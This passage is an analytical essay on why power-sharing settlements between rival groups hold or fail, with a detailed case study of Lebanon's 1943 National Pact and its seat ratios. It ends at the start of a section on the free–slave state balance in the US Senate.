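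Nagle observes that local agreements have become more common, for instance in Libya, while national ones have become rare. How rare they are depends on how power-sharing is defined. South Sudan's government and its opponents agreed in 2015 and again in 2018 to divide ministries and seats, which is power-sharing in O'Leary's broad sense but falls well short of Lijphart's model. Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart warn against treating the two as the same.

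His account is about whether leaders adopt power-sharing, and an arrangement that is hard to start may still last once it exists. 50 Shades of Federalism's *Getting to a Power-Sharing Agreement* likewise says adoption depends on agreement among domestic leaders, among foreign powers, and between those powers and their local clients. Yet some existing settlements still need outside attention. *Bumps in the road ahead* describes the British and Irish governments as no less central to keeping Northern Ireland's power-sharing working twenty years after the 1998 agreement. Such help continues long after the transition Walter describes.

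### Reading a failed settlement

Yemen can be made to fit every version of this view. Lijphart could point to the union's lack of formal autonomy and a formal veto, Hartzell and Hoddie to the armies that nobody merged, and Walter to the absence of an outside force to protect either side during a merger. Yemen is hardest for McGarry and O'Leary to explain, because the 1993 election adjusted the shares of power to match the vote, much as they recommend, and the south's leaders left soon afterwards. They could reply that flexible shares also need autonomy and minority protection. Because Yemen lacked so many of these measures, the case doesn't show which one mattered, or whether any would have been enough.

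Iraq shows how easily explanations that blame a settlement's design can multiply. McGarry and O'Leary defended its 2005 constitution as a liberal consociation. In *Iraq's Constitution of 2005*, Bogaards traces part of the country's later turmoil to that liberal design and to the temporary nature of its national power-sharing. Toby Dodge (2020), in *Iraq's informal consociationalism and its problems*, looks instead at the unwritten rules politicians used to form governments, and at the exclusion and corruption that came with them. If a failure can be blamed on rules that were too rigid, too loose or not really followed, then "bad design" can explain any outcome after the fact, so it can't predict which settlements will fail.

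To test the view, its defenders have to name the necessary rules and guarantees before they know how a settlement ended. They also need evidence about leaders' willingness to cooperate other than the settlement's collapse, or Lijphart's condition that leaders be willing can never be wrong. Nor should every foreign intervention count as an outside shock. An invasion that would have happened without any dispute over power shares is an outside shock, but if a group calls in a foreign patron because its partners refused it a larger share, the intervention is a consequence of that dispute.

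Guarantors raise a further problem, because foreign backing is part of a group's strength. Walter describes an outsider that protects the agreed terms against whichever side breaks them. An outsider that always protects the same group is instead adding to that group's strength. If the agreed shares of power collapse when it leaves, that supports the view that shares must follow strength.

Self-adjusting rules cannot show which view is right either, because their shares move with votes and both views expect them to do better than a quota when the shift is in votes. Settlements whose shares stayed fixed while one side became much stronger are a better test. If the leaders of such a settlement had carried out the recommended guarantees and it still broke down soon after the shift, that would count against this view, and several such breakdowns would be hard to explain away. Its survival would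 count in favour, provided that the stronger side could have gained by fighting and no outside army was there to stop it.

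## The view that power-sharing causes its own breakdown

Some critics of power-sharing think that its guarantees cause settlements to break down. They accept that guaranteeing each group a share of power can persuade enemies to stop fighting, but argue that these shares later reward uncompromising leaders and give each side better means of challenging the settlement. If they are right, a settlement can fail even when nothing outside it has changed either side's strength, and adding guarantees may make failure more likely.

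### Competing for one group's votes

Suppose a hypothetical electorate has 100 voters, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. The settlement reserves the presidency for A and the vice-presidency for B, and each group elects its own office-holder. One candidate for president wants to compromise with B, and her rival accuses her of selling out. If A's voters prefer the rival by 35 to 25, he wins, even if every voter in B would have preferred her. If the same happens in B, two hardliners have to govern together, each able to veto what the other wants.

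This is the core of Donald Horowitz's objection. His *Ethnic Power Sharing* (2014) notes that in Northern Ireland, more extreme parties displaced the moderates of both communities who had negotiated the 1998 agreement. Northern Ireland allots ministries by party vote, so outbidding can happen without a fixed quota as long as voters stay within their own communities. *Stopping the Violence but Blocking the Peace* (2021) argues that war can make the problem worse, because leaders who earned their reputations in ethnic fighting have no incentive to stop appealing to ethnicity.

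Horowitz also thinks that because majorities want majority rule, they accept the guarantees that minorities want against it only while they are weak, often after long violence. A majority may later recover its strength, and leaders who did not sign the agreement have less patience with it. He gives the example of the Greek Cypriots, who abandoned Cyprus's settlement in 1963. On this account, a later shift in strength is likely because the majority was weak when it agreed to the settlement.

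Horowitz contrasts consociation with "centripetal" designs, which give moderates a reason to form coalitions across groups before an election. Suppose all 100 voters in the example elect the president together, and B's leaders back the moderate from A instead of running their own candidate. She now wins 65 to 35. She will need B's votes again, so she has reason to keep her promises to B. Political scientists call this vote pooling. If group A grows but still splits in the same proportions, she keeps winning until A passes about 86 percent of the electorate. Vote pooling can therefore withstand a large change in population if the majority stays divided.

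Malaysia had a coalition of this kind. Before independence, the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes to fend off a charismatic Malay rival, so it formed an alliance with Chinese and Indian parties that compromised on ethnic claims. Over time the Malay party influenced how constituencies were drawn so that Malay votes counted for more, and after ethnic riots in 1969 a new generation of Malay leaders imposed terms that favoured Malays. The ruling coalition's Chinese and Indian parties won 40 seats in 2004 and 11 in 2013. Horowitz concludes that majorities dislike the limits his preferred design places on them too, and that it decays unless independent courts or electoral commissions protect it.

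Some versions are harder to manipulate. Since the late 1970s Nigeria has required a winning presidential candidate to have support in two-thirds of its states, and Indonesia and Kenya later adopted similar rules. Politicians cannot weaken the incentive to seek broad support by redrawing parliamentary constituencies, though they could still change the rules.

### Using a share to demand more

The political scientists Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild worry more about what leaders can do with guaranteed offices than about elections. In *Sustainable Peace*, they argue that power-sharing helps former enemies accommodate each other in the short term but does serious harm in the long term. Hoddie (2014), who defends power-sharing, sets out their reasoning in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*. The former enemies will disagree about how the settlement should work, and each will try to gain more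 authority. They can raise the stakes by demanding more power over decisions, or escalate their methods from speeches to boycotts and mass protests.

A share of government gives a community's leaders more ways to press its demands. Suppose a community wants more of the country's oil revenue. Without guaranteed offices, its leaders can petition and demonstrate. With a veto, they can also block the budget, and if they hold ministries, they can paralyse the cabinet by walking out. A regional government gives them money, officials and perhaps police, which they could use to hold a referendum on independence.

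In *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, Chapman and Roeder (2007) apply this reasoning to regional autonomy after wars in which one side wanted its own state. Regional leaders can use schools and memorials to strengthen a separate national identity, while the central government still claims the territory. Politics narrows to a dispute over which government decides what, and any gain for one is a loss for the other. Both sides keep the means to escalate, and each may believe it would win. Chapman and Roeder therefore prefer full partition into sovereign states, after which leaders of the remaining state tend to lose interest in the territory they gave up. Rothchild and David Lake likewise expected autonomous regions either to demand independence eventually or to lose their autonomy.

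Hartzell and Hoddie recommend some of the same institutions as safeguards, but a group can use army commands and regional governments to attack as well as to defend itself.

The danger may even prevent a settlement. Suppose a ruler's rival has a 0.3 chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing. The rival would accept a share of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, but the ruler could stop providing it at any time, so the rival asks for army commands as well. If those commands raise the rival's chance of winning to 0.6, the rival can then demand 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, leaving the ruler 0.52. The ruler refuses to share power because fighting immediately is worth more, at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

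*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) uses a formal model to show that rulers may refuse to share power even when refusal triggers a revolt. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) explain why a safer way to share power is hard to find. Where institutions are weak, a partner needs armed force to defend its share, and it can use the same force to overthrow the ruler.

### Dividing power among many bodies

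Instead of power-sharing, Roeder and Rothchild propose power-dividing, a system modelled largely on the United States constitution. It bars the government from legislating on the identities of competing groups, as that constitution bars Congress from favouring a religion. Groups then have less reason to fight for control of the state, because the state cannot award recognition or privileges to any of them.

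Power-dividing also spreads the remaining decisions among bodies that voters choose in different ways. A president, two legislative chambers, regional governments, school boards and water districts each answer to a different majority. A community that grows into a narrow majority might therefore win the presidency and still lose a legislative chamber and half the regions. People who vote together on schools may oppose each other on water, so new alliances can cut across the old division.

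Roeder's other example is India, which drew its states along linguistic lines, making it harder for Hindus and Muslims to organise as two blocs. He credits this with sparing India sustained religious conflict, which is generous given its repeated Hindu–Muslim riots. The American example also fits his argument poorly, since those institutions did not prevent the Civil War. Power-dividing reduces what a group gains from each extra percentage point of the vote, but a group that grows large enough can still win control of most decision-making bodies.

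### The trap in weak states

In *The Enemy Within*, Philip Roessler (2011) asks why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude other ethnic groups from government at the risk of civil war. His answer concerns states with weak institutions, where several leaders command armed followers from their own groups and wealth comes mainly from controlling the central government.

A ruler in such a state has good reason to bring a rival leader into government, because the rival supplies support and information from a community the ruler cannot reach, which makes rebellion there less likely. But the rival now has allies and perhaps soldiers in the capital, and neither leader can be sure that the other will not seize sole power. The ruler guards against a coup by filling the army and security services with loyalists. To the rival this looks like preparation for a purge, so the rival mobilises too and considers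 striking first. The ruler notices and tries to arrest, expel or kill the rival. A rival who escapes can raise a rebellion at home, where the government has just lost its best source of information.

Suppose the ruler faces a 20 percent chance of a successful coup if the rival stays in government and a 50 percent chance of civil war if the rival is expelled. The rebels would win only a quarter of those wars, so expulsion leaves the ruler with a 12.5 percent chance of losing power. The ruler therefore expels the rival, although this makes large-scale violence much more likely. In Roessler's data, former allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel in the three years after a purge than while they were represented at the top of government.

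In Roessler's view, South Sudan followed this sequence in 2013. President Salva Kiir stripped his vice-president, Riek Machar, of authority and then dismissed him along with the whole cabinet. On 15 December fighting broke out within the presidential guard. Kiir called it a failed coup and moved against Machar, who escaped and sought support for a rebellion among his fellow Nuer. Kiir had some grounds for suspicion, because Machar had tried to overthrow an earlier leader of their movement in 1991.

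Roessler thinks the ruling party might have given the rivals a way to compete without soldiers. This could work only if Kiir, as well as his rivals, accepted the party's restraints. The party was due to hold a convention in 2013 to choose its chairman and presidential candidate, but Kiir feared that he would lose and postponed it indefinitely.

Some rulers keep strong rivals in government. If the expelled rival in the example would win 60 percent of civil wars instead of 25 percent, expulsion would carry a 30 percent chance of losing power, so the ruler would do better to accept the 20 percent risk of a coup. The rival must also expect the ruler's group to fight its way back after a coup, or it will use its share of power to seize the rest. Roessler and Ohls conclude in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that power-sharing sustains itself only when each side could credibly threaten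 to recapture the state if excluded. This brings Roessler close to the view that shares of power must follow strength. If either side weakens, the other can exclude it more safely, the ruler through a purge or the rival through a coup.

### What else was on offer

Defenders reply that the critics compare power-sharing with arrangements that warring groups seldom had the chance to adopt. When Hoddie wrote in 2014, no country emerging from civil war had chosen power-dividing. Armed groups that accepted it would have to give up a guaranteed share of power and trust competing majorities to protect them. Hoddie adds that the result might resemble Russia, which after communism set up a powerful legislature to check its president, but the president came to dominate.

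Horowitz admits that vote pooling has a similar problem. A majority party usually accepts vote pooling only when it needs minority votes, or when no group can foresee who will benefit. Reformers have proposed vote-pooling systems for Bosnia, Northern Ireland and Belgium, but no consociation had adopted one when he wrote. *Power Sharing and Democracy in Post-Civil War States* argues that power-sharing remains the most viable route to even a limited form of democracy after civil war.

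A settlement that failed after ten years may still have been the best choice available if the realistic alternatives were more fighting or one side's victory. Governments also tend to share power where they already expect conflict, so a high failure rate would not by itself prove that power-sharing caused the failures.

It is harder to argue that partition was unavailable, since Chapman and Roeder list seven cases that followed civil wars between 1945 and 2002. Even if the signatories had no better option, the critics may also be right about what happens after signing. Spears (2002), in *Africa*, suggests that power-sharing may be least likely to work when it is most needed. Lanz, Nathan and Raffoul, writing for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), accept that power-sharing can freeze an unstable situation, but propose lasting forums where the parties keep negotiating as the distribution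 of power changes.

### Where the three views disagree

| | Shares must follow strength | Rules and guarantees can hold | Sharing causes its own breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a shift in strength cause breakdown? | Yes, once one side would gain by fighting | Only where important guarantees are missing | It can, but crises also arise without one |
| Can rules or guarantors absorb a shift? | Rules can absorb a gradual one; a sudden one needs a lasting outside enforcer | Yes, if guarantees overlap and outsiders protect disarmament | Group guarantees add to the danger; vote pooling or divided power may reduce it |
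| Which side breaks the deal? | The rising party after it has grown, or the declining party before an expected loss | Whichever side the guarantees fail to restrain or reassure | A recovered majority, a group using its offices to demand more, or a ruler or partner who fears a coup or purge |
| Does survival on paper count as success? | It shows only that nobody expected to gain by fighting | Yes, if peace holds and the groups still govern together | No, if the government cannot settle the questions that divide the groups |

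Settlements that collapse while numbers, arms, money and foreign backing stay steady would be telling evidence for the critics. When a group has grown stronger through births or foreign aid, the collapse fits the view that shares of power must follow strength. If the group grew stronger by using the ministries and commands the settlement gave it, the collapse fits both that view and Roeder and Rothchild's argument.

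Whether power-sharing rules hold may depend on the country. *Power sharing with weak institutions* (Powell 2024) argues that a powerful elite struggles to commit to limits on its own power where institutions have little credibility, so the same rules might hold in Belgium and fail in South Sudan. Scholars also disagree about the role of outsiders. Walter expects a guarantor to make the parties' promises credible, Horowitz thinks foreign sponsors can keep a deadlocked settlement in place, and Roessler and Ohls give more weight to the balance of threats between the groups.

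Knowing who broke a settlement does not always help distinguish between the views. A growing majority overthrowing a fixed quota is consistent with both Fearon's argument and Horowitz's. An attack by a declining party shortly before an election or census that would cut its share is more helpful, because fear of worse terms later explains it better than outbidding or deadlock does. Rwanda in 1994 is one case to check for that motive.

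The number of failures can depend on how success is defined. Of the roughly 20 power-sharing arrangements Horowitz identified, nine lasted more than five years, but he credits only four to six with a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing. A deadlocked settlement may govern badly, but it has not broken down as it would have in a takeover. If the critics count war, takeover and deadlock as proof that power-sharing fails, few outcomes could prove them wrong. The clearest evidence against them would be a settlement with extensive group guarantees whose leaders still resolved contested questions together a generation later.

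## Lebanon: did changing numbers break the National Pact?

From 1943 to 1989, Lebanon's parliament had six Christian deputies for every five Muslims. The ratio came from a bargain struck just before independence and stayed in place while the Muslim population grew faster than the Christian one. Civil war broke out in 1975 and lasted fifteen years. The ratio was never a simple count of the people living in the country, so Lebanon is a less clear case of a growing community outgrowing a fixed quota than it appears.

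### Who counted as Lebanese

Before the First World War, the Ottoman province of Mount Lebanon was at least two-thirds Christian. France took control after the war and in 1920 added the coastal cities and two farming regions. Apart from Beirut, these areas had Muslim majorities, so the enlarged state was about half Christian and half Muslim.

When silk production became unprofitable in the late nineteenth century, a large part of Mount Lebanon's population left, mostly for the Americas, and most of the emigrants were Christian. *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin 2009) shows that officials could change the balance between the communities by choosing which emigrants to count. In 1921 they counted only those who paid taxes in Lebanon, which raised the Christian share from 50.8 to 53.4 percent.

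Lebanon held its last census in 1932. Officials recorded 793,396 residents, of whom 50.0 percent were Christian and 48.7 percent Muslim, counting the small Druze community as Muslim. They also recorded 254,987 emigrants, 84.7 percent of them Christian. Christian leaders argued that emigrants were full citizens who had made the country richer. Muslim leaders replied that most emigrants paid no taxes.

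The table below uses Jaulin's figures to show how much depended on this argument. The last column divides the 55 seats of the parliament elected in 1943 between Christians and Muslims in proportion to the number of each counted.

| People counted in 1932 | Christian share | Christian and Muslim seats out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 50.0% | 28 and 27 |
| Residents and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 52.5% | 29 and 26 |
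| Residents and taxpaying emigrants | 53.3% | 30 and 25 |
| Residents and all emigrants | 58.5% | 33 and 22 |

Christian and Muslim leaders disputed even the count of residents. The patriarch of the Maronites, the largest Christian community, complained that officials had registered Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese. Muslim leaders objected to the inclusion of Armenian refugees. The census listed about 32,000 Armenians, and Christian residents outnumbered Muslim ones by only 10,477, so Muslims would have been the larger group without the Armenians. Some Muslims who rejected the new state, including the Tripoli leader Abdul-Hamid Karami, asked to be recorded as Syrian.

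The government divided public posts using a total of 875,252 people, 53.3 percent of them Christian. Jaulin thinks this total covers residents and emigrants who left after August 1924, when Lebanese nationality began. A total of residents and taxpaying emigrants fits better, because it matches the government's figure for Muslims, 398,208, exactly. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (1980) describes the six-to-five ratio of Christians to Muslims as the result of the 1932 census itself, but that ratio appears only when some of the emigrants are added to the residents.

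### From 32:22 to 30:25

In 1943 the Free French, under British pressure, agreed to let Lebanon hold elections and become independent. General Georges Catroux appointed Ayoub Tabet, a Protestant doctor, to run the state and organise the vote. The previous chamber had 22 Christian and 20 Muslim seats. Tabet expanded the electorate to include all emigrants who had formally opted for Lebanese nationality, about 160,000 people, 88 percent of them Christian. He then allotted 32 seats to Christians and 22 to Muslims.

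Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. Most Christian leaders, including the Maronite patriarch, refused to give up any seats. The Muslims turned to Egypt and Iraq, hoping they would persuade Britain to press Catroux. Catroux and the Egyptian prime minister, Nahhas Pasha, then settled on 29 seats to 24, which matched the ratio in Tabet's figures without the emigrants he had added.

Major-General Edward Spears, Britain's minister to Lebanon and Syria, proposed the final ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim seats, or 30 to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. Tabet's proposal would have given Christians a ten-seat majority, while both later proposals gave them a majority of five.

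No government ever held that census. In 1946 the Najjadeh, a Sunni movement, asked for one. Pierre Gemayel, who led the Phalange, a mainly Maronite party, answered that emigrants had as much right to be counted as anyone else. President Bechara al-Khoury kept postponing the count, but he also refused to reopen the ratio in the Christians' favour, recalling the uproar over Tabet's seats. At that stage the freeze protected both sides, because a census of residents might have ended the Christian majority and one that included emigrants might have enlarged it.

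### The bargain behind the seats

That same summer, Khoury and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni leader well known among Arab nationalists, reached a wider verbal agreement, which became known as the National Pact. According to *The Communal Pact of National Identities* (el-Khazen, 1991), Christians gave up French protection and Muslims gave up union with Syria. Lebanon would be independent, with what Solh called an "Arab face". Parliament elected Khoury president that September, and Solh became prime minister.

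The pact reserved the presidency for a Maronite, the office of prime minister for a Sunni and the speakership of parliament for a Shia. The speakership took a few years to settle, since Greek Catholics and Greek Orthodox also claimed it. In 1946 deputies chose a Greek Orthodox speaker over the Shia candidate, whose defeat led to street protests in his home district.

The offices were far from equal. Makdisi and Sadaka (2005), in *The Lebanese Civil War, 1975–90*, note that the president chaired the cabinet and appointed the prime minister and other ministers, though he had to consult the main political leaders first. The constitution also promised all communities fair representation in the cabinet and public employment as a temporary measure, but it set no end date and did not define "fair".

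The original division of offices followed political strength more closely than the census. In 1932 Shia made up 19.5 percent of residents and Sunnis 22.5 percent, yet Sunnis became the Maronites' main partners. El-Khazen argues that this was because Sunni leaders had the backing of Arab nationalists abroad and a real alternative in union with Syria. Most Shia and Druze leaders had no comparable programme to bargain with.

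The National Pact also depended on events outside Lebanon. Each community had given up a foreign patron and would judge the terms differently if that patron became attractive again.

### 1958: a crisis without much change in numbers

Syria and Egypt had conservative governments when Khoury and Solh made their agreement. By the mid-1950s soldiers had taken power in both countries, and Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a hero to many Lebanese Muslims, especially after the Suez war of 1956. President Camille Chamoun sided with the pro-Western Arab governments. He had also made enemies at home by helping to defeat several powerful politicians in the 1957 election.

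Egypt and Syria merged into a single state in 1958. That year, the Sunni leaders Saeb Salam and Rashid Karami, whose father had asked to be counted as Syrian, led an uprising against President Chamoun. The crisis ended under a new president, Fuad Chehab, who aligned Lebanon's foreign policy with Nasser's. The ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim seats in parliament did not change.

By 1958, only fifteen years had passed since the pact, too short a time for births to transform the balance between Christians and Muslims. Foreign backing had changed much faster. Union with Syria was possible again, and this time Nasser, the most popular leader in the Arab world, supported it. The way the crisis ended also suggests that foreign backing mattered more than numbers, because a change of foreign policy was enough to restore peace without any transfer of parliamentary seats.

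### How far the population had shifted by 1975

Nobody knows what share of Lebanon's people were Muslim when the civil war began. The government's published estimate for 1956 was 54 percent Christian and 44 percent Muslim. According to the US Library of Congress's Country Studies, critics rejected it because it relied on records from a welfare programme that tended to leave out Muslims living far from Beirut. Government statisticians stopped publishing figures by religion after the 1950s.

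The next widely cited figures date from 1986, in the middle of the war, when the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that Muslim communities made up 75 percent of the population and the main Christian ones 24 percent. It put the Shia alone at 41 percent. The Nation's *The World's Most Dangerous Census* reports that the Shia made up 29 percent of the voters on lists that appeared briefly on a government website in 2016. Voters are not the same as residents, but the gap suggests that the CIA's estimate for the Shia was too high.

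Later estimates are no firmer. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) summarises a research firm's study, which implies that Christians are about 31 percent of Lebanese nationals. The study's 1932 baseline of nearly 59 percent includes emigrants, so it exaggerates the decline among residents. L'Orient Today's *Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population* contrasts the politician Najib Mikati's figure of 19.4 percent with a historian's estimate of about 35 percent. *The Population of Lebanon* attributes such gaps partly to the civil registry, which usually records people in their family's place of origin, even if they have moved to Beirut or left the country.

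If the Muslim population grew half a percentage point a year faster than the Christian one after 1932, the resident figures imply that Muslims would have been roughly 55 percent of the two groups by 1975. If the difference was a full point, they would have been roughly 60 percent. A Muslim majority by 1975 is therefore very plausible, and the six-to-five ratio gave Muslims 45 percent of the seats. But the gap would have opened by only two or three points a decade.

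### The road to war

According to Makdisi and Sadaka, Muslim leaders repeatedly called for an equal division of power. Maronite leaders tended to ignore these calls because they feared what even a small loss of constitutional power might lead to. The economy had grown by about 7 percent a year since 1950, but the gains were uneven. The middle class was much larger in Beirut and the mostly Christian mountains than in the south and the Bekaa valley, where many Shia lived. In 1974 the Shia cleric Musa al-Sadr founded Amal, which called itself a "movement of the dispossessed".

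Armed Palestinian groups were growing stronger at the same time. Their numbers and activity in Lebanon increased after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. In the 1969 Cairo Agreement, the Lebanese government accepted their armed presence. After Jordan expelled the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 1970, southern Lebanon became its only base for operations against Israel. Palestinian fighters clashed repeatedly with the Lebanese army and with Christian parties.

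On 13 April 1975, the Phalange's leader was due to attend the dedication of a church in Ain al-Rummaneh, a Christian suburb of Beirut. A car tried to break through a checkpoint, and a gunfight killed four people, two of them Phalange members. That afternoon a bus carrying Palestinians, some of them armed, drove through the suburb. Gunmen opened fire and killed 27 passengers. The fighting that followed divided Beirut and then spread.

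### What numbers can explain

Imad Salamey, a political scientist in Beirut, gives population change a central role. In *Failing Consociationalism in Lebanon and Integrative Options* (2009), he argues that fixed quotas gave growing communities no peaceful way to enlarge their share, so they turned to confrontation in 1958, 1975 and 2008. He also considers where people lived. Greater Beirut grew from about 450,000 people in 1960 to 1,250,000 in 1975. Many of the newcomers were poor Shia who settled in an area of the southern suburbs that became known as the "belt of misery".

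Shia who moved to Beirut gained little political weight, because Lebanese citizens vote where their families were registered in 1932. A Shia family living beside the city's richer Christian suburbs still voted for the deputies of a village in the south. Salamey does not think it was a coincidence that the war's first front line ran between Shia Shiyah and Christian Ain al-Rummaneh.

His account explains why so many Lebanese resented the system and why people in some neighbourhoods were ready to fight. It explains the timing less well. In 1958, the official figures, though doubtful, still showed a Christian majority. In 1975, no election or census was about to change the shares, and the first battle was between the Phalange and Palestinians, who had no seats in parliament and were not seeking any.

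Rania Maktabi, whose 1999 article on the 1932 census is still cited by scholars, argues that Muslims were a majority from the beginning rather than gradually becoming one, and that "there was no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". Jaulin's tables only partly support her. The residents recorded in 1932 were almost evenly split, with Christians slightly ahead, and Muslims form a majority only if the emigrants and many of the Armenians are left out. But a near tie is also a poor reason to give one side a permanent majority and the strongest office.

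Maktabi's argument is about whether the shares were fair, and it does not explain the war. If anything, it makes population growth a less convincing cause, because a mismatch that existed from the start cannot by itself explain why the settlement worked for three decades and then collapsed. Jaulin (2006) similarly argues in *Lebanese Politics of Nationality and Emigration* that the shares reflected a political balance among leaders, usually with foreign sponsors, more than they reflected the population.

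### What the region can explain

The political scientist Brenda Seaver looks for the cause outside Lebanon. In a 2000 article quoted in *Stable instability* (2015), she concludes that regional turmoil can strain the agreement among leaders that power-sharing depends on. This explanation fits the dates much better, since one of Lebanon's two major crises before 1976 came after Nasser's rise and the other after the PLO's move from Jordan.

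Regional turmoil alone does not explain the breakdown, however. El-Khazen notes that the Arab–Israeli war of 1948 united Lebanese leaders, because the Arab governments agreed about it and nobody in Beirut had to choose between them. More recently, *Stable instability* describes how Lebanon avoided a new civil war while Syria was fighting one. A regional conflict seems to endanger the settlement mainly when it gives one Lebanese community a powerful ally against another, or forces the government to pick a side.

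El-Khazen argues that the armed Palestinian presence gave outsiders a veto greater than that of all the Lebanese communities combined. He says that Christians had become more willing to accept Arab causes by 1975, and that the communities could have settled their differences if Muslim leaders had not tied their demands to the Palestinians' military activity. Makdisi and Sadaka are less generous to the Maronite leadership. El-Khazen later sat in parliament with the bloc of a mainly Christian party, which may be relevant.

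The Palestinian forces had close to 8,000 fighters and did most of the fighting for their side in the early years. Their arrival was the kind of sudden change in strength that is dangerous according to the first view. In the earlier model, where a war destroys a fifth of what the sides are dividing, a group with a 45 percent share gains by fighting only when its chance of winning passes about 56 percent. A well-armed ally could raise its chance that far in a few years, while births might take a generation.

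El-Khazen's explanation does not easily account for the length of the war. Most Palestinian fighters left after Israel invaded in 1982, but the fighting continued for eight more years, while Lebanese militias grew stronger and Syrian and Israeli forces remained. By then the war had created armed organisations with their own incomes and territory, so its later course is weaker evidence of why it began.

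### Why the causes are hard to separate

The PLO came to Lebanon because of Israel's victory in 1967 and its own defeat in Jordan, not because of the six-to-five ratio. To that extent the shock came from outside. But Makdisi and Sadaka report that some Lebanese groups allied with the Palestinians to force the Maronite leadership to accept reform. Those alliances grew out of the quarrel over shares in government. If Muslim leaders had been satisfied with their share, the PLO would probably still have fought the Phalange, but with fewer Lebanese allies.

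The settlement may also have made the state too weak to cope. Salamey argues that the communities' vetoes prevented the government from acting, so citizens relied on their own sect for protection and looked abroad for help. Critics such as Roeder and Rothchild would expect this. Jordan's king could order his army to drive out the PLO, but a Lebanese president needed a Sunni prime minister's support to do the same. The same weakness had advantages in quieter years. No group could impose its ideology on the rest, and Lebanon had regular elections and a freer press than its neighbours.

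Population change therefore seems to have contributed to the grievance and to the alliances that made it dangerous, but not to have been enough to cause the war. The war began when it did because a new army had arrived. If Lebanon had given Christians and Muslims equal seats in parliament in 1970, it might still have gone to war, though fewer citizens would have been willing to join.

In February 1976, early in the war, President Suleiman Frangieh announced a reform plan that Syria had helped to negotiate. It would give Christians and Muslims equal numbers of deputies and have parliament elect the prime minister. The response is a partial test of whether the seat ratio was the main issue, because if it was, the plan should have had wide Muslim support. Instead Salam and the Druze leader Kamal Jumblatt, among others, demanded a weaker presidency and objected to putting in writing that the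 president must be a Maronite. The fighting grew worse that spring.

This is strong evidence that more than the division of seats was at stake, although an equal division might have worked in 1970, before thousands of people had died and while nobody yet hoped to win by force. It also suggests that the presidency, whose holder could choose the cabinet, mattered much more than the five extra seats that the six-to-five ratio gave Christians in a chamber of 55.

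### Taif

In October 1989, Lebanese deputies met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and agreed on terms to end the war. Parliament ratified them, but fighting continued for another year. Christians and Muslims would now have equal numbers of seats in parliament, with each half divided among its sects. The three highest offices stayed with the same communities, but much of the president's executive power passed to the prime minister and the cabinet. The reforms resembled those of 1976 but also weakened the presidency, as Muslim leaders had demanded then.

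Taif brought the division of seats closer to the likely makeup of the population, without a count. If Christians were about 40 percent of the population, the figure the political scientist Elizabeth Picard used in 1997, half the seats was still more than their share. The new ratio was also fixed, like the old one. Rosiny (2015), in *A Quarter Century of Transitory Power*, treats the agreement as a planned transition from guarantees for each community to a state that would not divide its citizens by religion. That transition has not happened. Syrian troops remained until 2005 and supervised much of what happened instead.

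Picard thinks the obsession with numbers is misplaced, because Lebanon does not run on majority rule and changing the numbers cannot reform it. Jaulin (2009) reports her argument that Christians had half the seats after the war but could not use them as a blocking minority. The government had drawn the constituencies for the 1992 and 1996 elections in a way that let Muslim voters elect most of the Christian deputies.

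This was possible because the law reserves each seat for a particular sect but lets all voters in the district choose who fills it. Suppose a district has 70,000 Muslim voters, 30,000 Christian voters and ten seats, five for each religion. If the Muslim voters support a single list, they choose all ten deputies, including the five Christians. This is a form of vote pooling, and Horowitz would see some merit in it. But to a Christian voter who wants a deputy to defend Christian interests, Christians seem to control much less than half of parliament under this rule.

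Christian parties have since campaigned for smaller districts, where more of their deputies would owe their seats to Christian voters.

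## The United States: free and slave states in the Senate, 1820–1861

Lebanon's leaders kept their ratio in place partly by never holding another census. In this period the United States held one every ten years and reallocated the seats in the House of Representatives after each. The free states of the North grew faster than the slave states of the South, so their majority in the House grew too. But the Constitution gives every state two senators, whatever its population. While there were as many slave states as free ones, the South could block bills in the Senate that it could not stop in the House.

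Southern leaders wanted above all to stop federal action against slavery. By 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved. They could not vote or hold office, and nobody consulted them about the compromises between North and South. Yet the Constitution counted three-fifths of them toward a state's population when allotting House seats, which gave white southern voters extra representatives. The settlement shared power and kept the peace among white politicians while keeping those millions enslaved.

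### How an equal Senate worked as a veto

Scholars call Congress's informal practice of admitting free and slave states in pairs the balance rule. No law required Congress to admit them in equal numbers.

| | Free and slave states | Free and slave-state senators | Free and slave-state House seats | Free states' share of the House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1820 | 11 and 11 | 22 and 22 | 105 and 81 | 56% |
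| March 1850 | 15 and 15 | 30 and 30 | 140 and 91 | 61% |
| End of 1860 | 18 and 15 | 36 and 30 | 147 and 90 | 62% |

The House figures are totals of the seats each state held at the time. The 1850 figures agree with *The Causes by Which the Union Is Endangered*, a Senate speech from that March in which Calhoun of South Carolina put the northern majority at 50. He left out Delaware, a slave state he considered neutral.

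The South's power to block antislavery bills in the Senate depended on northern allies as well as on the number of slave states. If every member had voted with his section in March 1850, an antislavery bill would have passed the House by 49 votes and tied in the Senate. A tie defeats a bill unless the vice-president votes for it, so the South needed one northern ally to be sure of blocking it, and it usually had several. In February 1819 the House voted to ban the import of more enslaved people into Missouri and to free children born into slavery there when they turned 25. The North then had two more senators than the South, but five northern senators joined a unanimous South and defeated both measures.

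Congress also followed the rule loosely. Ohio entered as a free state in 1803, and no slave state followed until Louisiana in 1812. In 1845 Florida and Texas gave the slave states a lead of 15 to 13, and the free states drew level only after Iowa joined in 1846 and Wisconsin in 1848. Unlike a fixed quota, which stays in force until someone changes it, Congress had to renew this balance whenever settlers filled a new territory, and the larger section had to agree each time.

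### Missouri and Maine, 1820

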